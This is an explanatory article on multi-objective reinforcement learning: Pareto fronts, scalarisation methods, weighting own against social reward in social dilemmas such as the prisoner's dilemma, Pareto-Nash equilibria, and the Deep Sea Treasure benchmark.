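# Multi-objective reinforcement learning and the trade-off between individual and social reward

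## Agents with several rewards: the basic ideas

Multi-objective reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning concerned with agents that learn from several reward signals at once. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program called the agent acts by trial and error, receives a number called the reward after each action, and learns over time to make the total reward as large as possible. A single reward is often not enough, because many problems involve more than one goal. The operator of a dam cares about both electricity and floods, and an agent that shares its surroundings with other agents may need to consider their rewards as well as its own. Work on this second kind of problem, in which one signal is the agent's own payoff and another measures how the others fare, draws on game theory as much as on machine learning.

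### Policies, returns and vectors of reward

*Thinking in Trade-Offs* (Röpke, 2026) explains the parts of a reinforcement learning problem using a traffic light at a single junction. The state is the length of the queue on each approach, and the actions are the signal's phases. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state (or gives a probability for each action), such as "give green to the longer queue". After each action, the light receives a reward equal to minus the number of waiting vehicles. The return is the sum of all rewards from now on, with each later reward multiplied by a discount factor γ for every step of delay.

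Suppose ten vehicles wait on the north–south road and four on the east–west road. Each green phase clears the whole queue on its road, and then one new vehicle arrives on each road. Under the longer-queue rule, the rewards are −14, −6, −3, −3 and so on, and with γ = 0.9 the return is −43.7. If the light serves the shorter queue first and follows the rule afterwards, the rewards are −14, −12, −3, −3 and so on, and the return is −49.1. Both choices earn the same reward at the first step, so the return is needed to show which is better.

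The states, the actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, the reward function, the starting distribution and the discount factor together make up a Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the next state depends on the current state and action and not on anything earlier. A multi-objective Markov decision process keeps all of this and changes one part: the reward function returns a vector, with one number per objective. In Röpke's junction the vector has two entries, minus the delay and a measure of safety. The value of a policy π then becomes a vector too, as Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, set out:

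$$\mathbf{V}^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t}\,\mathbf{r}_{t}\right]$$

Here $\mathbf{r}_t$ is the reward vector at step t, and the expectation averages over randomness in the environment and in the policy. Any two policies can be compared by their returns when there is a single reward, although they may tie. With two rewards, one policy may be better on delay and another on safety, and nothing in the decision process ranks them.

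### Pareto dominance and the Pareto front

Two outcomes are still easy to compare when one Pareto-dominates the other, meaning it is no worse on every objective and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of achievable outcomes that no other achievable outcome dominates. Röpke gives four possible settings of the traffic light, labeled A to D in the table. The last two columns are weighted sums, explained below.

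| Setting | Delay (minutes per vehicle) | Safety (0 to 10) | On the Pareto front? | Sum with weights 0.3 on delay, 0.7 on safety | Sum with weights 0.7 on delay, 0.3 on safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 9 | yes | 3.3 | −4.3 |
| B | 8 | 7 | yes | 2.5 | −3.5 |
| C | 12 | 7 | no | 1.3 | −6.3 |
| D | 9 | 7.5 | yes | 2.55 | −4.05 |

B dominates C, since it is equally safe and four minutes faster. Someone who cares only about these two objectives has no reason to choose C. None of A, B and D dominates another, because each reduction in delay also reduces safety. The front therefore rules out some options but does not determine which of the rest to choose. It can even include an outcome that is excellent on one objective and dreadful on the other, provided no other outcome matches it on the first.

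### Turning the vector into one number

To get from the front to a single policy, someone has to say how the objectives trade against each other. Scalarisation is any rule that turns the vector into one number to be maximised. In linear scalarisation the rule is a weighted sum:

$$u(\mathbf{V}^{\pi}) = w_1 V_1^{\pi} + w_2 V_2^{\pi} + \dots + w_d V_d^{\pi}$$

The weights are usually positive and add up to 1. Their ratio is what matters, and it works as an exchange rate. With 0.3 on delay and 0.7 on safety, one point of safety is worth 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3 minutes of delay, and A comes out best. With the weights reversed, a point of safety is worth less than half a minute, and B comes out best. The effect of the weights also depends on the units. If an engineer measured delay in seconds and kept the same weights, safety would have almost no effect on the sum.

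Weighted sums are popular because they work with any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. The return is a sum of rewards, so weighting the rewards at every step gives the same result as weighting the returns at the end. The designer can therefore combine each reward vector into a single number as it arrives and pass that number to the algorithm. Non-linear rules, such as one that favors balance between the objectives, generally do not allow this.

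The weights give a designer only clumsy control, though. In the table, A beats B whenever the weight on safety is above 0.5, so raising the weight from 0.49 to 0.51 changes the winner, but raising it from 0.55 to 0.95 changes nothing. No weights make D the best, although D is on the front. Hayes and colleagues illustrate the general problem with a power plant, where a designer cannot double the output simply by doubling the reward for it.

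### One policy now, or a set to choose from later

The choice between a single-policy and a multi-policy method depends on when the preferences become known. If the designer knows the weights in advance and does not expect them to change, a single-policy method is enough. It scalarises the rewards, trains once and returns one policy. If the weights are unknown or likely to shift, Hayes and colleagues recommend a multi-policy method, which produces a set of policies that contains a best one for every possible weighting (or every possible utility). The user then chooses by looking at outcomes instead of guessing at weights. However, multi-policy methods need more computation, and a large set is hard to choose from.

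They object to mixing the rewards by hand partly because it leaves the trade-off to the engineer. An engineer who tunes a single reward until the behaviour looks acceptable has tried only a few of the many possible mixtures, and may have stopped far from the best one. The engineer has also made a decision that belonged to someone else, such as a government that has to divide water between farmers and the people who live by the lake.

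Learning a separate value for each objective also makes an agent's behaviour easier to question. Suppose a household robot breaks a vase. If it has learned only one overall value, its owner can find out how much lower swerving would have scored, but not why. If it has learned separate values, the owner can see that swerving would have raised the chance of bumping into the dog by half a percentage point. The owner can then dispute that estimate, or accept it and argue that a bump wouldn't have hurt the dog.

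### Several agents, each with its own reward

A Markov game extends the single-agent decision process to n agents. At each step, every agent chooses an action, the joint action determines the probability of each next state, and each agent i receives its own reward $r_i$. Each agent's return therefore depends on every agent's policy. In many of these games, an agent sees only part of the state, such as the squares around it on a map.

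A Markov game has a vector of rewards, one for each agent. The problem becomes multi-objective for one agent when its designer gives it another reward besides its own. Own reward is what the environment gives the agent, while social reward is what the designer computes from the rewards of other agents or the whole group. There is no standard way to compute social reward. Some designers add up the others' rewards, some include the agent's own reward in the sum, and some take an average. The choice changes what a given weight means.

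The other agents also create a difficulty that is absent from the traffic light example. Garrido-Merchán (2026) points out in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that an agent can treat the others as part of its environment as long as their policies stay fixed, and the single-agent theory then applies exactly. The theory fails once the others are learning too, because the agent's environment changes as it trains. This also affects the Pareto front, which describes what one agent can achieve against particular partners. If those partners adapt to the agent, some compromises may no longer be achievable and new ones may become possible.

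### Social dilemmas

Own and social reward need not conflict. If two agents carry a table together, each does best by helping. The hard cases are social dilemmas, which Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) define for Markov games in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*. They divide the relevant policies into cooperating and defecting ones and measure the good of the group by the plain sum of all returns. A game is a social dilemma if three conditions hold:

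1. Whatever the others do, the group's total is higher if an agent cooperates than if it defects.
2. For every agent there is at least one situation, that is, one combination of policies of the others, in which it gains by defecting.
3. Every agent is better off when all cooperate than when all defect.

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, sort such dilemmas into two broad families. In a public goods dilemma, an agent must give up some of its own reward to provide something everyone shares, such as the upkeep of an irrigation channel. In a commons dilemma, an agent is tempted to benefit itself by depleting a shared resource, such as the stock of a fishery.

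The definition of a social dilemma has changed somewhat over time. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) introduced the sequential version, for two players. Its definition requires at least one of two motives for defecting. Greed is present when exploiting a cooperator gives a higher reward than cooperating with one, and fear when mutual defection gives a higher reward than being exploited. The definition does not require every act of cooperation to raise the total reward. Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect, and that if only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator −1. This game is a dilemma by the 2017 definition but not by that of Willis and colleagues, because cooperating with a defector lowers the total from 4 to 3. An agent that cared only about the total would therefore defect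 if it expected the other player to defect.

Leibo and colleagues also stress that cooperation in a Markov game is a property of a whole policy and comes in degrees. For example, a fisherman can take slightly too many fish or far too many. Researchers therefore have to choose a threshold that separates cooperating policies from defecting ones, and the three conditions apply to the two resulting groups.

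### The relative weight k

Different authors write the mixture of own and social reward in different ways, so their weights cannot be compared as they stand. A common scale is the relative weight k: what one unit of one other agent's reward counts for in an agent's objective when a unit of its own counts 1. The objective of agent i is then

$$r_i + k \sum_{j \neq i} r_j$$

Multiplying an objective by a positive constant does not change which policy is best, so any weighted sum that gives the other agents equal weight can be written in this form. A selfish agent has k = 0, while an agent with k = 1 weights everyone's reward equally and maximises the group's total.

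Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, list four conventions from the literature on altruism in games and note that simple transformations turn each into the others. Willis and colleagues use a fifth, in which each agent keeps a share s of its reward and divides the rest equally among the others. For each convention, k is the weight an agent puts on one other agent divided by the total weight it puts on itself. In the table, x is the weight on the social part, and "everyone" includes the agent itself.

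| Objective of the agent | k | k in a group of seven when x or s is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| own + x · (sum over everyone) | x / (1 + x) | 0.33 |
| (1 − x) · own + x · (sum over everyone) | x | 0.50 |
| (1 − x) · own + x · (average over everyone) | x / (n − (n − 1)x) | 0.125 |
| (1 − x) · own + x · (sum over the others) | x / (1 − x) | 1 |
| s · own + (1 − s) · (average over the others) | (1 − s) / ((n − 1)s) | 0.17 |

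An agent that weighs itself and the group "half and half" may thus value another agent's reward as much as its own or only one eighth as much. The equivalence also has a limit, because k cannot exceed 1 in the first three conventions but does in the fourth when x is above one half. The agent then values another agent's reward above its own. In addition, k has a fixed meaning only for weighted sums of rewards in comparable units. If the social reward is, say, the reward of whichever agent has least, then how much a unit of another agent's reward counts depends on which agent has least.

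The scale shows how much concern for others an agent needs before it will cooperate in a social dilemma. Suppose cooperating lowers an agent's own return by c and raises the others' combined return by b. The agent prefers to cooperate when kb > c, or equivalently when k > c/b. Under the first condition of Willis and colleagues, b > c, so equal concern for everyone (k = 1) is always enough to make cooperation attractive, and some smaller k is too. How much smaller depends on the game and on the others' behaviour, which can change b and c.

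### Why neither reward is enough alone

At k = 0, the learners face the same problem as boats sharing a fishery. A boat keeps the whole value of each extra fish it lands, while all the boats share the loss of future stock. Each learner finds that taking more increases its own reward, so they all take more and the shared stock collapses. This can happen without any learner being hostile to the others, and it leaves each of them worse off by its own measure.

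Pure social reward has a different problem. Many agents act on behalf of a user, but at k = 1 that user's reward counts no more than anyone else's. The agent will accept any loss for its user if the others together gain slightly more. It will also keep cooperating with partners who exploit it, as long as the total rises. If the designer computes the social reward from the others' rewards alone, the user's losses do not count at all.

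Adding the rewards together also doesn't protect any individual from getting nothing. An agent that maximises the total prefers a division of 12 and 0 to one of 5 and 5, regardless of who gets the 0. Hayes and colleagues list fair outcomes for several participants among the goals that a single reward may be unable to express.

Learning from a shared reward is also difficult, even when the group's total is exactly what the designer wants. If all agents receive the same team reward, an idle agent earns as much as the ones that do the work, and the effect of any one agent's actions is hard to separate from everyone else's. Working out how much each agent's action contributed is called the credit assignment problem. Hughes and colleagues cite the resulting "lazy agent" as a reason why simply optimising group reward does not work. An agent's own reward is usually much more closely tied to what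 it has just done, so it may be worth keeping in the mixture as a training signal even if the designer cares only about the group.

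## A prisoner's dilemma in which an agent weighs both payoffs

The prisoner's dilemma is the best-known social dilemma and is small enough to work through by hand. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. The payoffs below come from Garrido-Merchán's running example, and each cell lists the agent's payoff first and its partner's second.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
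|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Agent defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A selfish agent defects whatever its partner does, because defecting earns 5 instead of 3 if the partner cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects. A selfish partner reasons the same way, so both get 1 when both could have had 3. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing its own choice alone. The group's total is 6 if both cooperate, 5 if only one does and 2 if neither does.

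### How much the partner has to count

Now let the agent maximise its own payoff plus k times its partner's. If the partner cooperates, cooperating scores 3 + 3k and defecting scores 5 + 0k. If the partner defects, cooperating scores 0 + 5k and defecting scores 1 + k. The agent therefore cooperates with a cooperator when

$$3 + 3k > 5, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad k > \tfrac{2}{3},$$

and with a defector when

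$$5k > 1 + k, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad k > \tfrac{1}{4}.$$

Cooperating with a defector takes less altruism than cooperating with a cooperator, because the agent gives up less and the partner gains more. Against a cooperator, the agent loses 2 by cooperating and the partner gains 3. Against a defector, the agent loses 1 and the partner gains 4. If the partner cooperates with probability p, the agent's expected loss is 1 + p and the partner's expected gain is 4 − p. The threshold is therefore (1 + p)/(4 − p), which rises from 1/4 when p = 0 to 2/3 when p = 1.

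Some prisoner's dilemmas have only one threshold. In an earlier paper on sharing rewards, Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) use a game in which a player who defects earns 1 and a player who cooperates gives 3 to the other, so the payoffs are 4, 3, 1 and 0. Whatever the partner does, a player who cooperates gives up 1 and the partner gains 3. The single threshold is therefore k = 1/3, which they express as each player keeping three quarters of its reward. Lowering the highest payoff from 5 to 4 thus removes the range of k in which an agent would cooperate with a defector but defect against a cooperator.

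### The same threshold in different units

In a convex mixture, where own reward has weight 1 − x and social reward has weight x, the value of x that corresponds to the threshold of 2/3 depends on how social reward is defined. The conversion formulas from the previous section give x = 0.4 if the social reward is the partner's payoff, 0.67 if it is the sum of both payoffs and 0.8 if it is their mean.

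| Social reward in the mixture | x at k = 1/4 | x at k = 2/3 | k when x = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner's payoff | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Sum of both payoffs | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.5 |
| Mean of both payoffs | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.33 |

The weight 0.4 appears twice in the table, under one convention as the point where an agent stops exploiting cooperators and under another as the point where it starts cooperating with defectors. An agent with x = 0.5 always cooperates if its designer used the partner's payoff as the social reward, but it exploits cooperators if its designer used the sum or the mean.

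Apt and Schäfer add α times the total payoff to a player's full own payoff, which puts the threshold at α = 2. This can be calculated from what they call the appeal factor of a deviation, which is the deviator's gain divided by the group's loss. A player who defects on a cooperator gains 2 while the total falls from 6 to 5, so the appeal factor is 2/1 = 2. Willis and colleagues express the threshold as the share of its own payoff that a player keeps, which here is 0.6. The same degree of concern can therefore be reported as 0.4, 0.6, 0.67, 0.8 or 2.

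The convention can even change within a paper. In *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017) mix an agent's own payoff with its partner's when there are two players, but with the average payoff of all five players in a five-player game. A weight of 0.5 means k = 1 in the two-player case but would mean k = 1/6 in the five-player game. Any comparison with thresholds measured in larger games, such as Commons Harvest and Clean Up, requires this conversion first.

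### One agent's options against a fixed partner

People use "trade-off" to mean what one agent can do against a fixed partner, what a pair could achieve together, or what two agents actually reach when each follows its own objective. These three differ even in this small game.

If the partner always cooperates, the agent chooses between (3, 3) and (5, 0), with its own payoff written first. If the partner always defects, it chooses between (0, 5) and (1, 1). Neither option dominates the other in either case, so the agent faces a trade-off in both, but the trade-offs differ. *Game-Theoretic Understandings of Multi-Agent Systems with Multiple Objectives* (Lin, He and colleagues, 2025) gives a more practical example, in which two neighbouring traffic lights each balance throughput against fairness between queues, and the cars that leave one junction join the queues at the other. Whether one light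 can move more cars without being less fair depends on its neighbour's signal plan.

The agent can also randomise. Suppose it cooperates with probability q against a partner that always cooperates. Its own expected payoff is 3q + 5(1 − q) = 5 − 2q, and its partner's is 3q. As q goes from 0 to 1, the outcome moves along a straight line from (5, 0) to (3, 3). The weighted objective is

$$(5 - 2q) + k \cdot 3q = 5 + (3k - 2)\,q,$$

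which is also linear in q. It is largest at q = 0 when k is below 2/3 and at q = 1 when k is above it. At exactly 2/3, every q scores 5, so the objective gives the agent no reason to prefer one mixture to another. A designer who wants something in between cannot get it by adjusting k.

A constraint does the job easily. Let the agent maximise its own payoff on condition that its partner gets at least 1.5. The condition requires 3q ≥ 1.5, and own payoff falls as q rises, so the agent cooperates with probability 0.5 and gets 4. (An agent that aims for a particular division of reward, as in the work on social value orientation, can also stop partway along the line.)

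### What the pair could achieve together

The front of joint outcomes is found by comparing the results that the two players could reach by changing their choices together. It contains (5, 0), (3, 3) and (0, 5), along with the straight lines from (3, 3) to each of the other two. Mutual defection is not on it, since mutual cooperation gives both players more.

When an agent faces a defector, defecting for a payoff of (1, 1) is efficient, because cooperating would help the partner at the agent's own expense. Mutual defection is inefficient only if both players can change their actions together. The pair's outcome can therefore be inefficient even when each agent's choice is efficient given what the other is doing.

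A central planner that chose both players' actions would never choose mutual defection, whatever positive weights it put on their payoffs. If it counts the second player's payoff at k times the first's, it chooses mutual cooperation for any k between 2/3 and 3/2. For k below 2/3, it has the first player defect while the second cooperates. At k = 0.1, the planner therefore chooses (5, 0), while two separate agents who each have k = 0.1 both defect and get (1, 1).

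### What two agents reach as both care more

Suppose the designer raises k for both agents together. The two thresholds divide the results into three ranges.

| k of both agents | Stable outcome | Payoffs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/4 | Mutual defection | 1, 1 | 2 |
| Between 1/4 and 2/3 | One exploits the other | 5, 0 or 0, 5 | 5 |
| Above 2/3 | Mutual cooperation | 3, 3 | 6 |

In the middle range, each agent's best response is the opposite of the other's action. The two agents have identical objectives, but one gets 5 and the other gets 0, and which gets which depends on how learning happens to start rather than on the game. There is also an equilibrium in which both randomise. At k = 0.5, each cooperates with probability 2/3 and gets about 2.56 on average, but learners tend to drift away from this equilibrium because a small shift by one agent towards either action pushes the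 other towards the opposite one. A designer who tracked only the total payoff would see it rise from 2 to 5 to 6, and would miss that one agent's payoff fell from 1 to 0 in the first step.

The constraint from the earlier example also gives a different result when both sides adapt. If the agent cooperates half the time, a selfish partner would defect, because that raises the partner's payoff from 1.5 to 3. The agent can then satisfy the constraint by cooperating one time in eight, but its own payoff falls from 4 to 0.875. If both agents maximize their own payoff while leaving the other at least 1.5, they settle at cooperating about 18% of the time, and each gets exactly 1.5.

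### Altruism alone and altruism shared

Against a selfish partner, an agent with k below 1/4 defects and gets 1, while an agent with k above 1/4 cooperates and gets 0. Cooperating lowers the agent's payoff by 1 but raises the partner's by 4, so the total rises. If both agents have k above 2/3, each gets 3, whereas two selfish agents get 1 each.

The choice of k is therefore also a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two owners each decide whether to build an agent with k = 0 or k = 1, and each cares only about the payoff of its own agent. As in the original game, two agents with k = 0 get 1 each, two with k = 1 get 3 each, and in a mixed pair the selfish agent gets 5 and the altruist 0. Each owner is better off choosing k = 0 whatever the other chooses, so they won't both choose k = 1, which would benefit them both, unless they can agree to do so or one designer controls both agents.

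The result depends on the game, however. Peysakhovich and Lerer study the stag hunt, in which two players can hunt a stag together for a high payoff or forage alone for a safe one, and a player who hunts alone gets hurt. Suppose joint hunting gives each player 2, foraging gives 1 and hunting alone gives −2. A selfish agent hunts only if it thinks its partner will hunt with probability above 3/4. With k = 1, the agent also counts the harm to a partner who hunts alone, and the required probability falls to 3/8. It is then much more likely to start hunting, and a selfish partner that notices will start hunting too, because joint hunting gives it a higher payoff than foraging. In their experiments with this two-player game, making one agent prosocial worked almost as well as making both prosocial.

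In the prisoner's dilemma, a selfish partner that notices cooperation responds by defecting, and Peysakhovich and Lerer warn that a prosocial agent may be exploited in a social dilemma. They also tested a five-player game in which the success of a joint project depends on whoever puts in the least effort. Coordination stayed poor even when all five agents were prosocial.

### Pareto-Nash equilibrium

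Nash equilibrium requires each player to have a single payoff. When each agent has a vector of rewards, the natural extension is the Pareto-Nash equilibrium, a joint policy in which no agent can change its own policy alone and get a reward vector that Pareto-dominates its current one. *Distribution-Valued Games* (2021) traces the idea to Lloyd Shapley's work of the 1950s.

Give each agent in the prisoner's dilemma two objectives, its own payoff and its partner's, and check the four outcomes:

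- From mutual cooperation, a player who defects moves from (3, 3) to (5, 0).
- From mutual defection, a player who cooperates moves from (1, 1) to (0, 5).
- From one-sided exploitation, the exploiter can move from (5, 0) to (3, 3), and its victim from (0, 5) to (1, 1).

Each of these moves improves one objective and worsens the other, so all four outcomes are Pareto-Nash equilibria, including the mutual defection that both players would like to escape. The concept rules out no pair of policies in this game, even randomised ones, because an agent that cooperates more always lowers its own payoff and raises its partner's.

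Lin and colleagues prove that a joint policy is a Pareto-Nash equilibrium exactly when some set of strictly positive weights, which may differ between agents, makes it an ordinary Nash equilibrium of the game with weighted rewards. In the prisoner's dilemma, k = 0.1 for both agents supports mutual defection and k = 1 for both supports mutual cooperation, while k = 0.1 for one and k = 1 for the other supports exploitation. The set of Pareto-Nash equilibria includes the equilibria for every choice of positive weights, so it is bound to be large when different weights lead to different behaviour.

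In one direction of the proof, if an agent could move to a dominating reward vector, its weighted sum would rise under any positive weights, so it was not at a Nash equilibrium. The other direction uses geometry. Against fixed opponents, the reward vectors an agent can reach in a matrix game form a shape with flat sides and corners, and every undominated point of that shape maximizes the weighted sum for some positive weights. Markov games need an extra step because an agent's return is not linear in its policy. Lin and colleagues therefore describe a policy by how often it leads the agent to take each action in each state, since the return is linear in those frequencies.

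*On Existence, Mixtures, Computation and Efficiency in Multi-objective Games* (2018) points out an inconsistency in the early literature, where an outcome can be a Pareto-Nash equilibrium in unrandomised strategies but not in randomised ones. Setting D of the traffic light in the previous section shows how. Neither A nor B dominates D, but an engineer who tossed a coin between A and B would get an average delay of 9 minutes, the same as D's, and an average safety of 8, which is higher than D's 7.5. This problem does not arise in the prisoner's dilemma because each player has only two actions.

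### Repetition with memory

So far, cooperation has required the agents to care about each other. Selfish agents can also sustain it if they meet repeatedly and remember what happened. Suppose both follow a strategy called grim trigger: cooperate until the other defects, then defect forever. With discount factor γ, a player who keeps cooperating gets 3 in every round, worth 3/(1 − γ) in total. A player who defects gets 5 once and 1 in every later round. As Garrido-Merchán works out, cooperating is at least as good when

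$$\frac{3}{1-\gamma} \;\ge\; 5 + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad \gamma \ge \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

At γ = 0.4, cooperating is worth 5 and defecting 5.67, but at γ = 0.6 cooperating is worth more, at 7.5 compared with 6.5. Two selfish agents need memory to sustain cooperation, because a policy that ignores the past cannot punish defection. Without memory, their only equilibrium is mutual defection in every round, however patient they are.

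Tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move, punishes less and so requires more patience. The tempting deviation is to alternate between defecting and cooperating, which brings 5 and then 0 in each pair of rounds instead of 3 and 3. Cooperation therefore holds up when 3 + 3γ ≥ 5 + 0γ, or γ ≥ 2/3. This is the same inequality that an altruist faces against a cooperator, with γ in place of k. A player who defects against tit-for-tat leaves its partner with 0 now and, on returning to cooperation, gets 0 itself one round later, so weighting its own future payoff has the same effect here as weighting its partner's payoff.

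*Transforming the Dilemma* (Taylor and Nowak, 2007) treats kin selection and direct reciprocity as two of five mechanisms that each transform the payoff matrix of the prisoner's dilemma. *Evolution of Cooperation*, which combines kin selection and reciprocity in matrix games, derives a condition of the same form for each. If a cooperator gives up c so that the other player gains b, cooperation is stable when r > c/b, where r is the share of encounters between like individuals, or when w > c/b, where w is the probability of knowing the other's strategy beforehand.

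The parallel with reciprocity is limited. Raising k above 2/3 eliminates the equilibrium in which both players defect, but repeating the game does not, because players who both expect permanent defection have no reason to cooperate. Repetition instead adds many better equilibria. According to the folk theorem, sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any pair of average payoffs that the game allows and that gives each player more than 1, the amount a player can secure by always defecting. The pair (4, 1.5) from the constraint example is one of these. One player alternates between cooperating and defecting, and the other keeps cooperating because the alternative is 1 per round.

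Repetition also fails to sustain cooperation between selfish players if they know when the game will end. No rounds follow the last one, so they defect in it. Their choices in the second-to-last round then cannot affect what happens in the last, so they defect there too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, so they defect throughout the game.

In reinforcement learning, an experimenter can therefore change whether cooperation is possible without changing the rewards. Garrido-Merchán warns that comparing an agent with memory to one without it measures what the two can represent, not how well they learn. The discount factor also affects whether cooperation is possible, since 0.4 and 0.6 fall on opposite sides of the grim-trigger threshold.

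Altruism can also undermine the threat of punishment. A little altruism helps cooperation. With k = 0.2 for both players, the patience that grim trigger requires falls from 0.5 to about 0.37. Above k = 1/4, however, an agent would rather cooperate with a defector than defect in return, so its threat to defect forever is no longer credible. An agent with k between 1/4 and 2/3 would still exploit a cooperator who cannot punish it.

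## Gridworld benchmarks: outcomes a weighted sum cannot select

In the prisoner's dilemma, a planner who chooses for both players can reach every corner of the front, including mutual cooperation, by adjusting k. In other problems, some compromises on the front, such as the traffic light's setting D, are not selected by any weights. Researchers often study this in gridworlds, small maps on which an agent moves one square at a time, because they can calculate the whole front and measure how much of it a learning method finds. The best-known example has one agent and no social reward, but the same difficulty can arise when a designer combines own and social reward in a weighted sum.

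### Deep Sea Treasure

In Deep Sea Treasure, a submarine searching the seabed has to balance the value of a treasure against the time it takes to reach it. *A Review of the Deep Sea Treasure Problem* (Cassimon, Eyckerman and colleagues, 2021) describes the task. The submarine starts in the top left corner of a grid ten squares wide and eleven deep, and can visit 60 of the squares. It can move up, down, left or right, and the result of each move is deterministic. Each step gives a time reward of −1. The episode ends when the submarine reaches one of ten treasures, and the value of that treasure is the second reward.

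Bumping into the seabed or wandering without finding treasure only wastes time, so the front consists of ten outcomes, one for the shortest route to each treasure. The table lists these outcomes for the original treasure values. The last column shows the value each treasure would need for its outcome to lie on a straight line between the outcomes for the nearest and farthest treasures.

| Treasure value | Steps by the shortest route | Value on the straight line |
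|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 14.7 |
| 3 | 5 | 28.3 |
| 5 | 7 | 42.0 |
| 8 | 8 | 48.8 |
| 16 | 9 | 55.7 |
| 24 | 13 | 83.0 |
| 50 | 14 | 89.8 |
| 74 | 17 | 110.3 |
| 124 | 19 | 124 |

The values of all eight treasures in between fall well below the line. A part of the front that lies below a straight line between two achievable outcomes is called a concave region, and here it includes every outcome except the two ends.

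Not every version of the task has this shape. The default *Deep-Sea-Treasure* map in MO-Gymnasium, a widely used software library, has a convex front, and users have to select the concave map themselves. Weighted sums do well with the convex map's treasure values. *A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (2020) reports that they found eight of the ten outcomes and predicts that better-chosen weights would find all ten. A good score on Deep Sea Treasure therefore means little unless the researchers say which map they used.

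### What linear scalarisation recovers

Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, keeps a table with an estimate for every action in every state. Each estimate is the return the agent can expect if it takes that action and then acts as well as possible. After each step, the algorithm moves the estimate for the action just taken towards the reward received plus γ times the best estimate in the next state. The multi-objective version keeps a separate estimate for each objective and scalarises them to choose an action.

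Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, tested this on the concave map. They trained an agent for 400,000 steps on each of eleven weightings, which ranged from all the weight on one objective to all of it on the other in steps of 0.1. They repeated this with ten random seeds and set γ to 0.9. They also tested two alternatives, Chebyshev scalarisation and Pareto Q-learning, both explained below. Hypervolume in the table is the area of the outcomes that a method's solutions dominate, measured from a fixed bad outcome.

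| Method | Outcomes found | Hypervolume |
|---|---|---|
| Linear scalarisation | 2 | 777.66 |
| Chebyshev scalarisation | 3 | 779.28 |
| Pareto Q-learning | 9 | 801.82 |
| True front | 10 | 801.84 |

Linear scalarisation found only the nearest and farthest treasures. With γ at 0.9, the best choice switches when the weight on treasure is about 0.30, so four of the eleven weightings favour the nearest treasure and seven favour the farthest. A finer grid of weights would locate the switch more precisely but find no other treasures. The hypervolume barely reflects the missing outcomes, since these two extremes already cover 97% of the area.

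Van Moffaert and Nowé (2014), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning using Sets of Pareto Dominating Policies*, had obtained the same two treasures with ten evenly spaced weightings. *Pareto Conditioned Networks* (2022) compared a neural network with two baselines. The network recovered the whole front, while one baseline found only the two ends.

The underlying result dates from 2008, when Vamplew, Yearwood and colleagues argued in *On the limitations of scalarisation for multi-objective reinforcement learning of Pareto fronts* that scalarisation has fundamental limitations as a way of finding Pareto-optimal policies. They also presented three benchmarks with known fronts. *An empirical investigation of value-based multi-objective reinforcement learning for stochastic environments* states their finding more narrowly, saying that linear scalarisation cannot find deterministic policies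 whose expected returns lie in concave regions of the front. The restriction to deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state, is important.

### Why no weights select the middle

Suppose an agent can choose between three policies worth (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10), where the first number is its own return and the second is its partner's. None of them dominates another. With weight w on its own return and 1 − w on its partner's, they score 10w, 4 and 10(1 − w). One of the extremes always scores at least 5, so no value of w selects the middle policy.

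The result is the same with a relative weight k. The agent prefers (4, 4) to (10, 0) when 4 + 4k > 10, which requires k above 1.5. It prefers (4, 4) to (0, 10) when 4 + 4k > 10k, which requires k below 2/3. No k meets both conditions. As the designer raises k past 1, the agent switches directly from keeping everything to giving everything away.

Even an algorithm that maximised the weighted sum perfectly would never choose (4, 4), so more data or a larger network would not help. A designer who tries many weights and sees only two kinds of behaviour therefore cannot conclude that only two kinds exist.

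### Chebyshev scalarisation

A different scalarisation can select the middle. Chebyshev scalarisation starts from a reference point **z**, an ideal outcome with the best value seen so far on each objective (usually plus a small constant). It then scores a policy by its largest weighted shortfall from that ideal:

$$d(\mathbf{V}) = \max_{o}\; w_o\,\lvert V_o - z_o\rvert$$

Here o indexes the objectives, and the policy with the lowest score is selected. With reference point (10, 10) and weights of 0.5, the policies worth (10, 0) and (0, 10) both score 5, because each falls short by 10 on one objective. The policy worth (4, 4) falls short by 6 on both, so it scores 3 and is selected. The same policy is selected whenever the weight on the first objective is between 0.375 and 0.625.

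The formula works well for comparing complete outcomes, but Q-learning has to compare actions partway through an episode. Its update relies on the return being a sum. If one continuation is better than another from some state onwards, it must still be better after adding whatever the agent has already received. This holds for weighted sums, because the earlier reward adds the same amount to both scores, but not for Chebyshev scores.

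For example, suppose rewards are undiscounted and the agent collects (6, 0) on its way to a junction, where it can continue to either (4, 4) or (0, 8).

| Choice at the junction | Score of the continuation alone | Total for the episode | Score of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 4) | 3 | (10, 4) | 3 |
| (0, 8) | 5 | (6, 8) | 2 |

If the agent considers only future rewards, it prefers (4, 4). Over the whole episode, it would have done better with (0, 8), because it already had plenty of the first reward. The right choice at the junction depends on the rewards the agent collected on the way there, which an ordinary Q-table does not record. The designer could add them to the state, but the table would then need separate entries for every total the agent might arrive with.

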